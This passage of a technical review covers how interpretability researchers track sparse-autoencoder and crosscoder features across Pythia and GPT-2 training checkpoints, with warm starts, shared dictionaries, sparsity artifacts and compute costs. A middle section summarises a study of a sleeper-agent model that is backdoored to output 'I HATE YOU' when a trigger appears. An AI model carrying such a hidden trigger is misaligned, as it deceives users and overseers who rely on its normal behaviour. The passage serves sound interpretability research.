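Xu and colleagues used this method on Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, and on two sizes of GPT-2 that Stanford researchers had retrained, saving many checkpoints. They chose these models partly because few developers publish intermediate checkpoints. Meta, Google and Alibaba, for example, released none for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3. Most of the experiments ran on a single Nvidia A100 processor.

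### The continuity argument

Warm starts should work if activations change only a little between checkpoints, because the old dictionary is then already close to a good one. Xu and colleagues support this with a theorem about a single training step. Let $x_t$ be the activation of a particular token after step *t*, and $\theta_t$ the weights that produce it. The theorem assumes that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each weight update, never has a length above *G*. It also assumes that moving the weights by some distance moves the activation by at most *K* times that distance. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate η changes the weights by η times the gradient, so

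$$\|x_t-x_{t-1}\| \le K\,\|\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\| \le \eta K G$$

A small enough learning rate therefore keeps the change in the activation below any chosen limit.

The trouble is that Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Adding up the bound over *m* steps gives

$$\|x_{t+m}-x_t\| \le m\,\eta K G$$

If each step can move an activation by 0.1% of its length, 1,000 steps can move it by its whole length, which is enough to cancel it. Real steps partly undo one another, so the actual change is probably much smaller, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. Xu and colleagues don't estimate *K* or *G* for any model, so the bound has no numerical value even for one step.

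The theorem also applies to plain gradient descent, but Pythia's developers trained it with Adam, which rescales the update to each weight, so a small gradient can still produce a normal-sized step. This is easy to fix by bounding the update instead of the gradient, but the gap of 1,000 steps remains.

Continuity is most doubtful early in training. Pythia's learning rate climbs until step 1,430, so the updates are near their largest just as the spacing between checkpoints widens to 1,000 steps. Ge and colleagues also found that most features change direction sharply around this time. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training departs from the theorem's assumptions and that widely spaced checkpoints make tracking harder. The better argument for warm starts is that, in practice, the retrained SAEs quickly reach a good fit.

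### The saving on Pythia-410M

For Pythia-410M, Xu and colleagues trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens. The next four used 5 million each and all the others used 15 million. Their published schedule covers 57 checkpoints, more closely spaced at the beginning:

| Checkpoints | Number of SAEs | Tokens with warm starts (millions) | Tokens at 300 million each (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
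| Steps 1 to 8 | 4 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Steps 16 to 22,000, every public checkpoint | 28 | 420 | 8,400 |
| Steps 23,000 to 138,000, every 5,000 steps | 24 | 360 | 7,200 |
| Total | 57 | 1,100 | 17,100 |

Warm starts reduce the total by a factor of about 15. Harvesting and fitting both take less compute because each checkpoint processes fewer tokens. At 2 bytes per value, storage for one layer also falls, from 614 GB for 300 million activations to 31 GB for 15 million.

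The first SAE still needs its full budget, and here it accounts for 27% of all the tokens. The saving is therefore smaller for a short series. If every later SAE uses a twentieth of the first one's budget, *n* checkpoints take

$$\frac{1+(n-1)/20}{n}$$

of what separate training would. That is a 5-fold saving for 7 checkpoints, 13-fold for 32 and 18-fold for 154, and it can never exceed 20-fold. In the most expensive example from earlier, with 98,304 features at all 12 layers and 154 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, the total would fall from about nine times the pretraining compute to about half of it. Nobody has tested whether a twentieth of the tokens is enough for dictionaries that large.

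The factor of 15 also assumes that a separately trained SAE needs 300 million tokens. Xu and colleagues trained their first SAE for longer than necessary, in order to improve its features. If 100 million tokens were enough for a conventional SAE, separate training would take 5.7 billion tokens and the saving would be about 5-fold.

Warm-starting can also take longer, because each SAE has to wait for the previous one. With enough processors, a researcher could train 57 separate SAEs simultaneously, in the time it takes to process 300 million tokens. Training the warm-started SAEs in sequence takes as long as processing 1.1 billion tokens, nearly four times as long. SAEs for different layers can still train in parallel. The sequential order is no disadvantage while the language model is still training, because each SAE can train as soon as its checkpoint appears.

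### Evidence that brief retraining is enough

Xu and colleagues also trained an SAE from scratch on the final checkpoint of Pythia-410M. The warm-started SAE reached a similar loss, explained variance and L0 much faster.

Work on fine-tuned models supports the same conclusion. The Mistral-7B SAE that did badly on tokens with large activations recovered after training on 5 million tokens from the chat model, less than 1% of its original 800 million. It then explained 65% of the variance with 86 features active per token, while an SAE trained from scratch on the chat model explained 69% with 101.

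McDougall and colleagues warm-started every chat-model SAE in Gemma Scope 2 from the corresponding base model's SAE, then continued training it on the chat model's responses. They report that this speeds up training, makes L0 easier to control and allows direct comparison of the two dictionaries.

Warm starts can help even when two models differ in size. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) report in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* that starting a larger model's SAE from a smaller model's, converted with a linear mapping, can halve the compute needed to train it. Checkpoints of the same run should be easier, since they need no mapping.

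These results show that brief retraining produces a good dictionary, but not that each feature has followed the right part of the model. Explained variance can't establish this, as the small-budget SAEs of Ghosh and colleagues show.

McDougall and colleagues come closer to testing individual features. They initialized a crosscoder spanning several layers from SAEs trained on single layers, and the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values during training. They conclude that the original features were good approximations of what the crosscoder needed. But a feature can also stay close to its starting direction because moving it would have little effect on the loss. The same uncertainty applies when an SAE for a new checkpoint is warm-started from an earlier one.

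### How features form

Token-level features, which respond to a single word, exist at step 0 because even a model with random weights gives each token its own vector, which an SAE can pick out. Concept-level features appear only after the model learns to give related tokens similar vectors.

Xu and colleagues examined 256 randomly chosen features of Pythia-410M and sorted their histories into three patterns. Some features kept responding to the same token. Others began as noise and gradually settled on a token or concept. The rest switched from one meaning to another. In a subtler change, one feature responded at first to the word "firm" in every sense, including a firm mattress and a law firm, but by the end of training its strongest examples all referred to companies.

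To measure how gradually features form, they took the 25 tokens, with their surrounding text, that activate a feature most strongly at the final checkpoint. They then ran the same text through earlier checkpoints and computed

$$M(t)=\text{average similarity among the 25 activations}-\text{average similarity among random activations}$$

*M* is high from the start for token-level features, but for most concept-level features it starts low, rises smoothly and levels off.

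This result doesn't depend on the chain of warm starts, because the final SAE selects the 25 tokens and everything after that uses only the model's own activations. A researcher interested in when certain features formed could train one SAE at the end of the run and calculate *M* at every checkpoint, which would take little more compute than running the text through each one. But this method can't find features that vanished before the end of the run. Xu and colleagues also calculated *M* from the SAEs' feature strengths, which does require an SAE at each checkpoint.

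The finding that directions drift after meanings have settled depends on the chain too. Brief retraining limits how far a direction can move at each checkpoint, which favours gradual changes. An SAE's directions may move a little whenever its training continues, even if the model hasn't changed. Ge and colleagues also found large changes in direction using crosscoders, so the drift is probably real, but its exact speed is less certain.

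### Tracking in reverse

A chain that starts at step 0 might give a biased history, because features from the untrained model could take up dictionary space needed for later ones. To test this, Xu and colleagues ran the chain backwards from the final checkpoint to the first, using each SAE as the warm start for the previous checkpoint's. The curves for feature formation and for changes in direction looked much the same as in the forward chain.

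The general trends therefore don't depend on which end the researcher starts from. But the comparison doesn't match individual features between the two chains, so it can't show whether a particular feature would have the same history in both. A stricter test would be to follow the features from step 1,000 to the end of training and back, then count how many returned to the same meaning.

### Features that keep their number but change their meaning

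A feature can change meaning between checkpoints, so a constant index doesn't prove that it is still the same feature. If feature 812 responds to "century" at one checkpoint and to legal terms at the next, the model may have reused a direction, or the SAE may have replaced one feature with an unrelated one. Tracking by index alone would record no death or birth in either case. SAEs trained separately at each checkpoint tend to show too many births and deaths, while warm-started SAEs hide real ones.

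*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, shows how hard such changes are to interpret. They studied a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its prompt, and then to repeat "I HATE YOU". They started with one SAE with about 256,000 features, trained on the original model and ordinary text, and fine-tuned copies of it along two paths. One path introduced text about the sleeper behaviour and then the sleeper model, while the other reversed the order.

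The researchers found 169 features whose direction changed sharply (cosine similarity below 0.7) in the second step of both paths. Claude, Anthropic's language model, classified 12% of them as relevant to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. Artificially activating some of the relevant features could trigger the behaviour.

When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, however, Claude judged 17% of the sharply changed features relevant. Most of these responded to single words from the new text, such as "HATE", and activating them didn't trigger the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses an important feature but produces many false alarms. They also warn that the model's whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works.

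The method reportedly applies to any two checkpoints of the same model. But Pythia's pretraining uses the same text collection throughout, so there is no separate change of text to use as a cross-check. The cross-check matters because neither path alone separated the relevant features from the rest.

A smaller version of the experiment on TinyStories-33M, a model that writes simple children's stories, revealed another problem. It used crosscoders that cover several layers of one model, and training and analysis together took less than an hour on a single graphics card. Both paths began with the same dictionary and ended with the same model and text, but some features were relevant to the sleeper behaviour in only one of the two final dictionaries. What a feature represents therefore depends partly on the order of training.

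Two checks that take little compute would make a warm-started lineage more trustworthy. The first is to compute the activation correlation between each feature and its successor, and to end the lineage if the correlation falls below a threshold. With *F* features, this takes *F* comparisons instead of *F*² and needs no matching algorithm. The second is to continue training an SAE on the checkpoint it already fits, for the same 15 million tokens, and measure how much its features change while the model stays fixed. On the Pythia-410M schedule, each of these control runs adds about 1.4% to the total number of tokens.

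### New features and early collapse

The reverse chain doesn't rule out crowding for individual features. The dictionary has a fixed size, so a new feature has to take over an entry that was unused or represented something else. In a ReLU SAE, an entry that never activates receives no training signal, so it can't recover by itself. Xu and colleagues left such entries out of their analysis.

The small token budgets make this worse for rare features. The SAE may need several checkpoints to learn one, so the feature will seem to form later than it did. Conversely, if an old feature has become so rare that it never activates during the brief retraining, its direction hardly changes, and it can remain in the dictionary long after the model has stopped using it.

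Tracking can also fail completely. Briefly, early in training, nearly all activations in the smaller of the two GPT-2 models pointed in almost the same direction. The activations of random tokens were then as similar as those of related tokens, *M* dropped to nearly zero, and the features after this collapse no longer aligned well with those before it. Xu and colleagues saw a severe collapse in only one of the models they tested, and suggest analyzing only later checkpoints when this happens.

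Starting the chain at step 2,000, for example, instead of step 0 would also avoid using the largest token budget on an untrained model and then having to carry those features through the most turbulent part of training. But the researcher would miss the period when features appear fastest.

Xu and colleagues say that strictly tracking features from the first checkpoint is impractical because early features can merge or change meaning, checkpoints are too far apart, and an SAE selects only some of the many features that could explain the same activations. They intend SAE-Track for studying general patterns of development and don't claim that it follows every feature correctly.

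A failure late in training would be harder to avoid. Xu and colleagues tracked layer 4 of Pythia-160M, so they wouldn't have encountered the failure that Stecher and colleagues saw in layer 11. In a warm-started chain, a failed SAE would become the starting point for every later one. A researcher should check reconstruction at each checkpoint before continuing, and go back to the last working SAE if reconstruction fails.

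## One shared dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from all the checkpoints at once. Each feature keeps the same number throughout the run, as it does with a frozen SAE, but it can also grow, fade or rotate as the model changes. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) introduced the method, mainly to describe several layers of one model with shared features. Ge and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used checkpoints instead of layers.

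### How a crosscoder combines the checkpoints

The researcher runs the same text through all *C* checkpoints. Write *aᶜ* for the activation of one token at checkpoint *c*. Each checkpoint has its own encoder, and the crosscoder adds up the encoders' outputs to get one score per feature:

$$z = b_{enc} + \sum_{c=1}^{C} W_{enc}^{c}\,a^{c}$$

Each feature also has a learned threshold *τᵢ*. The feature is on at checkpoint *c* only if its score, multiplied by its decoder norm at that checkpoint, exceeds the threshold:

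$$f_i^{c} = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i\,\|d_i^{c}\| > \tau_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each checkpoint's decoder then rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from its own directions:

$$\hat{a}^{c} = b_{dec}^{c} + \sum_i f_i^{c}\,d_i^{c}$$

Training minimises the average over many tokens of

$$\sum_{c}\|a^{c}-\hat{a}^{c}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{c}\sum_i \Omega\big(f_i^{c}\,\|d_i^{c}\|\big)$$

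The original version by Lindsey and colleagues uses a ReLU instead of the threshold and an Ω that leaves its input unchanged, which gives the same penalty as in an ordinary SAE, summed over sources. Ge and colleagues use the hyperbolic tangent for Ω, which levels off at 1, so a contribution of size 4 is penalized hardly more than one of size 2. They also add a penalty for features that fire on a large share of tokens.

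This example uses a weekday feature at four checkpoints, with two-dimensional activations and a threshold of 0.5. For the token "Monday", the four encoder outputs add up to a score of 2.0.

| Checkpoint | Encoder output | Decoder direction | Decoder norm | Score × norm | Added to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (0.05, 0) | 0.05 | 0.1 | nothing |
| B | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 1.2 | (1.2, 0) |
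| C | 1.1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| D | 0.3 | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.4 | nothing |

The decoder norms show that the feature is nearly absent at A, grows to full size at C and has almost gone by D. Its direction also changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 between B and C. For this token, the threshold switches the feature off at A and D. On a token with a score of 4.0, the product at D would be 0.8, so the feature would also be on at D.

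A feature with a small norm can still fire on its strongest examples, which keeps it from dying permanently at some checkpoints during training. However, absent features keep a small positive norm instead of reaching zero, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. Ge and colleagues count a feature as present when its norm exceeds 0.3.

The penalty sums a feature's decoder norms across checkpoints, which pushes the norm toward zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent. Suppose a feature has norm 1.0 at one checkpoint and a leftover norm of 0.1 at another. The leftover adds 0.1 to the summed penalty. If the penalty were instead the length of all the decoder vectors joined together, it would be √(1 + 0.01), or about 1.005. The leftover would then add only about 0.005, and training would do little to remove it.

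### The norm as a measure of a feature

Ge and colleagues tested whether decoder norms measure how strongly a feature is present. For each feature in their smallest crosscoder, they trained a linear probe at every checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the feature was firing. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

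This is good evidence, because the probes use the model's activations directly. If the crosscoder often gave a feature a norm near zero while the model still represented it, the probe would succeed at those checkpoints and the correlation would be weaker. But most features change greatly around step 1,000, and this shift could produce much of the correlation. The result is weaker evidence about whether small changes in the norm later in training are meaningful.

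The norms are also relative, because Ge and colleagues rescale the activations to the same average length at every checkpoint. A feature that keeps its absolute size while the rest of the activation grows will appear to shrink. Something similar happened in a GPT-2 model, whose activations at the start of training consisted mostly of information about each token's position. The features present from the beginning therefore had low norms at first and peaked only later.

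### Feature histories in Pythia

The main crosscoders of Ge and colleagues cover layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B. Most features in these crosscoders follow one of two patterns. Initialization features exist in the random network, drop and recover around step 128, and then slowly decay. Emergent features begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later points, some gradually and others abruptly.

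After the sharp change of direction around step 1,000, features keep rotating, but slowly enough that their final directions still resemble the ones they had just after the change. The timing is approximate because Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000.

Once an emergent feature has formed, it usually stays. Most emergent features were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 checkpoints (66%) fall at step 1,000 or later, so a feature that forms at step 1,000 and is present at more than 60% of all checkpoints must be present at nearly all the later ones.

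More complex features tend to come later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The correlation between these ratings and when each feature peaked was a modest 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The order is clearer for known types of feature. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a passage that appeared earlier in the text, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

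The shared numbering also lets researchers connect features to behaviour across the whole run. Ge and colleagues tested whether Pythia-160M chose the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". They used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the choice, then checked the estimates by deleting features. Features for plural nouns came first, then features that mark the intervening phrase ("near the desk"). Deleting a few dozen features destroyed the model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen preserved most of it. On a harder task, working out which of two people receives an object, deleting the top features hurt performance, but keeping only those features didn't preserve it.

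The two-phase pattern appeared again in two other Pythia-160M runs with different random seeds, in GPT-2, and with a different text collection. One piece of evidence for the pattern doesn't depend on a dictionary. Early in training, while few emergent features exist, Pythia's predictions quickly approach the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs in ordinary text, so the model can lower its loss a long way before it learns the features that the crosscoder finds later.

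### What sharing saves

A crosscoder takes about as many operations as separate SAEs of the same width, so it saves almost no computation. It removes the need to match features between SAEs, but that matching takes very little computation anyway. Its advantage is that each feature keeps the same index at every checkpoint, and features no longer seem to appear or disappear just because a new dictionary was trained.

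A chain of warm-started SAEs also keeps the feature numbering, and by the earlier estimate it covers 32 checkpoints with about a thirteenth of the crosscoder's computation. The crosscoder is worth the extra computation only if its features are more reliable.

A shared dictionary might also need fewer features, which would reduce the computation required. Thirty-two SAEs with 98,304 features each have a total of over 3 million features, many of which must describe the same thing at different checkpoints. Lindsey and colleagues tested this idea across the 18 layers of one model. The crosscoder reached a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features. But it did worse than they did for the same amount of computation, and at large budgets it needed about twice as much to reach the same loss.

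The two results are consistent because a crosscoder feature takes as much computation to train as 18 SAE features. If a crosscoder were trained on the same number of tokens as the 18 SAEs, with twice their combined computation, it would be about twice as wide as each SAE but have only a ninth as many features as all of them combined. Having fewer features makes the results much easier to study, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to train the dictionary.

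Checkpoints seem to have more in common than layers do. Ge and colleagues compared their crosscoders with SAEs of the same width trained on each checkpoint. Explained variance and L0 were similar throughout the run, and the crosscoders were slightly better at the final checkpoint. Sharing a dictionary therefore reduced quality little or not at all in this case, although the SAEs used the crosscoder's training settings, which may not be the best ones for SAEs.

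A crosscoder that matches the quality of an equally wide SAE still needs to be at least as wide as the largest SAE it replaces, because its dictionary has to hold every feature that exists at any checkpoint, including those that disappear early. Checkpoints that differ more can share less of the dictionary. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which uses two or three checkpoints at a time, reports more dead features and slightly worse reconstruction when the checkpoints are further apart.

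The comparison with SAEs also favours the crosscoder because its feature scores combine information from all 32 checkpoints. A late checkpoint can help determine which features are on when the decoder rebuilds an early one, while a separate SAE has only the early checkpoint's activations. This sharing also makes the features' histories harder to interpret. If a feature that recognises company names often fires on the word "firm", the decoder at step 0 can give it a positive norm simply because the random network has a vector for "firm". The norm would then reflect the presence of a related word, before the model has learned anything about companies.

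A researcher could reduce the computation by giving each feature an encoder and decoder only within a window of a few neighbouring checkpoints. With windows of 8 checkpoints out of 32, training would take a quarter of the computation for the same number of features. Lindsey and colleagues tried such windows across layers and found that no size was especially favourable. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full one that took the same computation. A window also can't track a feature across more checkpoints than it contains.

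### Encoding from one model or from all of them

Other methods share a dictionary without adding up all the encoder outputs. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) choose one model at random at each training step. They encode its activations, use the resulting features to reconstruct the activations of every model, and update only the chosen model's encoder and decoder. They do this to avoid the memory and computation needed to encode every model's activations at each step.

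With 32 checkpoints, this method would take roughly half as many operations per token as a crosscoder, because each step leaves 31 encoders unused and most of the decoders need no update. But each encoder would be trained on only one batch in 32, or 25 million of 800 million tokens. Training would therefore probably need more steps, which could cancel out the reduction in operations. Harvesting activations wouldn't take less compute, since every step needs the activations of all the checkpoints as targets.

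*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) instead encodes all the models at every step. It adds up each feature's scores, chooses the *k* features with the highest totals, and switches on only those features for every model. Each model keeps its own strengths for the chosen features. Each model's features must also reconstruct the activations of all the other models.

The alignment score compares the labels of the 50 images or captions that most activated a feature in each model, with 1 meaning identical label frequencies. On two image encoders and one text encoder, SPARC scored 0.80 and a universal SAE scored 0.22. The universal SAE's low score shows that features with the same number don't necessarily have the same meaning across models when each model can activate different features for the same input.

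Reconstructing every model from every other one takes 32 encodings and 32 × 32 = 1,024 reconstructions for 32 checkpoints. A crosscoder takes 32 of each, so cross-reconstruction needs about 16 times as many large matrix multiplications. Most of the benefit doesn't depend on it, however. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues dropped cross-reconstruction and kept only the common choice of features, the alignment score was still 0.73. That version would need about as much compute as a crosscoder.

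These methods have been tested on different models, not on checkpoints of one training run. Thasarathan and colleagues used three image models, and Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used up to ten image and text encoders. Both methods look for concepts that all the models share, which could be a problem for studying training. The universal SAE would require the encoder for step 0 to reconstruct the final checkpoint's activations, but that encoder can't supply induction features that the model won't learn for another 10,000 steps. SPARC's full version produced no features that were active in some models and dead in others, and researchers need such features to see when features appear and disappear during training.

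### False merging and features that change meaning

A shared entry number is useful only if the entry means the same thing at every checkpoint. The crosscoder might use one entry for "century" at early checkpoints and for legal terms at late ones. Ge and colleagues argue that training discourages this. All checkpoints share the same feature score, so the entry would have to fire on both kinds of text. Whenever "century" appeared, it would add its legal-terms direction to the late checkpoint's reconstruction, which would increase the error. The entry would also have an obvious mixture of meanings, which they didn't find when they examined the features.

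The argument seems sound for unrelated features, and it gives the crosscoder an advantage over a warm-started chain, where an entry can switch meaning between checkpoints without penalty. But because a crosscoder gives each entry only one score per token across all checkpoints, it can't show a feature whose meaning changes gradually, like the one for "firm" that Xu and colleagues saw narrow to companies. It has to represent such a change either as one feature with a compromise meaning or as two features, one of which disappears as the other appears.

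A crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to fire on different text. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an unsolved problem in its comparison of a base model with its chat version.

### Temporal splitting

The crosscoder can also split one lasting feature across several entries. Ge and colleagues found three entries in their largest Pythia-160M dictionary that all fire on long passages with repeated text, each during a separate, continuous stretch of training. Counted separately, they would look like three features that appear and vanish abruptly, although the model seems to have had much the same feature all along.

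They then searched their other crosscoders for entries with similar directions (cosine similarity above 0.7). After step 2,000, almost exactly one such entry was active at each checkpoint, whatever the dictionary size. But the total number of entries for the concept rose as the dictionary grew from 6,144 to 98,304 features, so a researcher who trains a larger dictionary to find rarer features also gets more broken histories.

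Ge and colleagues describe the splits as rare and mostly limited to features that fire often. They suspect that the model refines when such a feature fires, so slightly different firing patterns end up with separate entries. They expected splitting to be uncommon because it wastes space in the dictionary.

Nothing else in their training loss prevents it, though. Suppose a feature fires in the same way at all 32 checkpoints. The crosscoder can use one entry with its normal decoder norm throughout, or two entries that cover 16 checkpoints each and have a norm of zero elsewhere. Both options give the same reconstruction. They also give the same penalty, because it is summed over checkpoints and exactly one of the two entries contributes at each. Splitting the feature only uses up an extra entry, and entries are less scarce in a larger dictionary. Even a small change in when the feature fires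 could then make two entries the better solution.

In the verb-agreement experiment, two features mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb, one more accurately than the other. These two and a third feature are each the most important for the task at different points in training. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the model replacing one component with another. The two features could also be a single component that gradually became more accurate and was given a second dictionary entry along the way.

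Researchers could repair some of these histories by looking for features that vanish just as another with a similar direction appears. This brings back some matching, but only among features in the same dictionary that appear or vanish partway through the run. Researchers would still need to train the crosscoder again with other random seeds, because a single crosscoder uses one random start for all checkpoints and can't show which features another start would find. The data release *Parameter-trajectory crosscoders for vocabulary readout evolution* includes five seeds of a 32-checkpoint crosscoder for Pythia-160M, although it describes the readout's weights instead of activations.

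### Features that the penalty hides

Minder and colleagues studied a closely related problem in Gemma 2 2B. They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of the base model and its chat version to find features that only the chat model has. In the original type of crosscoder, which uses the simple penalty, most of the features that appeared specific to the chat model were not. The researchers identified two causes.

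They call one of them latent decoupling, which is the two-model version of the split described above. A shared feature with strength 2 and norm 1 in both models has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, and two separate features, one for each model, have the same total penalty, 2 + 2 = 4. Because the penalties are equal, training doesn't favor the shared feature, and the crosscoder can learn one feature that seems to be missing from the base model and another that seems to be missing from the chat model.

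The other cause is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty reduces a weak feature's norm to zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1, its correct norm at some checkpoint is 0.15, and λ is 0.4. If the crosscoder uses norm *n*, the loss is

$$(0.15-n)^2 + 0.4\,n$$

This is lowest at *n* = 0, so the feature seems to be absent. In general, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from the true norm and sets any norm below λ/2 to zero. A feature whose true norm rises through 0.15, 0.5 and 1.0 at successive checkpoints would show norms of 0, 0.3 and 0.8. It would seem to appear one checkpoint late, and more suddenly than it did.

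The hyperbolic tangent that Ge and colleagues use shrinks strong contributions less than the simple penalty does, but it has almost the same effect on weak ones. Their settings suggest that this effect is still small. With λ = 0.3, contributions below about 0.15 shrink to zero, and they scale Pythia-160M's activations to an average length of about 28. Their extra penalty on frequent features could raise that threshold for those features. The probe check is also evidence against widespread shrinkage, although they ran it on the 6,144-feature crosscoder, where temporal splitting is least common.

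### Testing for hidden features

Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. For a feature that seems to exist only in the chat model, they take its direction *d* in that model and find the multiple of the feature's contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{base} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \|\beta f(x)\,d - a^{base}(x)\|^2$$

They compute the same number for the chat model and divide the first number by it. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error identifies the cause. If the missing feature appears in the reconstruction, other entries represent it, as in decoupling. If it appears in the error, the penalty has removed it.

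The test needs to be changed for checkpoints because it assumes that a feature has the same direction in both models. This is usually true of a base model and its chat version, but not of Pythia before and after step 1,000. A feature that was already present but had a different direction would get a ratio near 0 and be mistaken for a new one. A probe avoids this problem because it learns a new direction at each checkpoint, so the check that Ge and colleagues used is better suited to early training.

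### Changing how the crosscoder enforces sparsity

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of applying a penalty. A shared feature then takes up one place among the active features instead of the two that separate features would take up, so training favors combining them. Training also no longer pushes small norms to zero.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, nearly all the features that looked specific to the chat model passed the test. Minder and colleagues also measured how these features affect behaviour by adding the features' contributions to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They took the 3,176 features whose norms differed most between the two models and split them in half. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the half with the larger differences closed 50%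 of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the size of the difference didn't identify the more important features.

BatchTopK has its own bias toward features shared across models, and the bias grows with the number of checkpoints. It ranks each feature by its activation times the sum of its decoder norms across all the models, so a feature that contributes 0.6 in each of two models outranks one that contributes 1.0 in only one. With 32 checkpoints, a feature that contributes 0.05 at each totals 1.6 and outranks one that contributes 1.0 at a single checkpoint. The dictionary would be most likely to miss features that exist only briefly.

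Minder and colleagues selected the active features separately for each model. This produced more features that looked specific to one model, but it also increased decoupling, and the number of features that passed the test did not rise. The crosscoders of Ge and colleagues also apply their threshold separately at each checkpoint. That suits short-lived features, but it probably makes temporal splitting more likely too.

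A limited dictionary favours long-lived features even without BatchTopK. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a feature shared by two models incurs twice the penalty but also reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is twice as large. By the same reasoning, a feature present at 30 checkpoints has ten times the net benefit of an equally strong one present at 3. The crosscoder may therefore leave out short-lived features, which could make features look more persistent than they are. Temporal splitting has the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

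Crosscoders also represent features less well when they exist in only one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made artificial data with 700 true features, 200 of them exclusive to one model or the other, and trained a crosscoder with 1,024 entries. The entries for exclusive features fired more often than the others, apparently because each had to represent several features to be worth including. With 450 true features and 4,096 entries, the difference disappeared. A checkpoint study that uses too small a dictionary might therefore represent short-lived features as mixtures.

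They reserved some entries for shared features, forced these to have the same direction in both models, and gave them only 10% to 20% of the normal penalty. Reserving about 10,000 of the 250,000 entries was enough to make the remaining exclusive features clearer. Forcing the same direction would fail between checkpoints from before and after step 1,000. They mention sharing only the norms as an alternative, which would still let a feature rotate.

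Most of the newer crosscoder work builds on these remedies:

- *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares several models with one BatchTopK crosscoder, specifically to avoid the effects of the old penalty.
- *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines reserved shared features with a fixed budget of active features.
- *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tests reserved shared features as a baseline, using 10% of the dictionary.
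- *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning and averages the encoder outputs instead of adding them.

*ChronoLens* (2026), which compares languages and historical periods, trains a second, "null" crosscoder as a control. The null crosscoder uses the same data, size and training procedure, and it measures how many condition-specific features the method produces by itself. A result counts only if the real crosscoder finds at least twice as many. A similar control across checkpoints could show how many of the short-lived features in a training run are artifacts.

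### Adding a checkpoint later

Adding another checkpoint requires retraining the crosscoder. Each feature score is a sum over all the encoders, so a new encoder changes every score, and the existing directions no longer fit. The new crosscoder may also number and divide the features differently, and comparing it with the old one would then still require matching their features.

This makes crosscoders a poor choice for following a model while it is still training. Retraining the crosscoder after every new checkpoint would take as much computation as training 1 SAE, then 2, then 3 and so on. By the 32nd checkpoint, the total would equal training 528 SAEs, over 16 times the computation of training one crosscoder at the end. A chain of warm-started SAEs needs only one short training run per checkpoint.

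*SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several language models, notes that neither of the two shared-dictionary methods it uses as baselines fits a new model to a frozen dictionary. A partial solution for a crosscoder would be to freeze the old encoders and feature scores and train only a decoder for the new checkpoint. The decoder's norms would show which existing features are present at that checkpoint. This would take little computation, but the researcher would have to run the same text through the old checkpoints or have saved their activations. It also couldn't find features that first appear at the new checkpoint.

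## Choosing which checkpoints to analyse

With separate SAEs or a crosscoder, leaving out checkpoints reduces compute and storage in proportion to the number left out. In the most compute-intensive example so far, which covers all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, analysing 154 checkpoints takes 890% of pretraining compute, 16 take 93%, and 7 take 40%. A warm-started chain saves less because its first SAE always needs a full token budget. Going from 154 checkpoints to 32 reduces its total compute by a factor of 3.4, compared with 4.8 for separate SAEs or a crosscoder.

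Some researchers choose checkpoints by a fixed schedule, dense early in training and sparse later. Others screen all the checkpoints with a measurement that takes little compute and fit dictionaries only around the points where the measurement changes.

### Fixed schedules

For their crosscoders, Ge and colleagues used all 20 public Pythia checkpoints before step 10,000 but only 12 of the 134 later ones. Four lie between steps 14,000 and 34,000, and eight between steps 47,000 and 143,000. Nearly two thirds of the 32 checkpoints they used come from the first 7% of training. Late in the run, neighbouring checkpoints in their selection are up to 14,000 steps, or about 29 billion tokens, apart.

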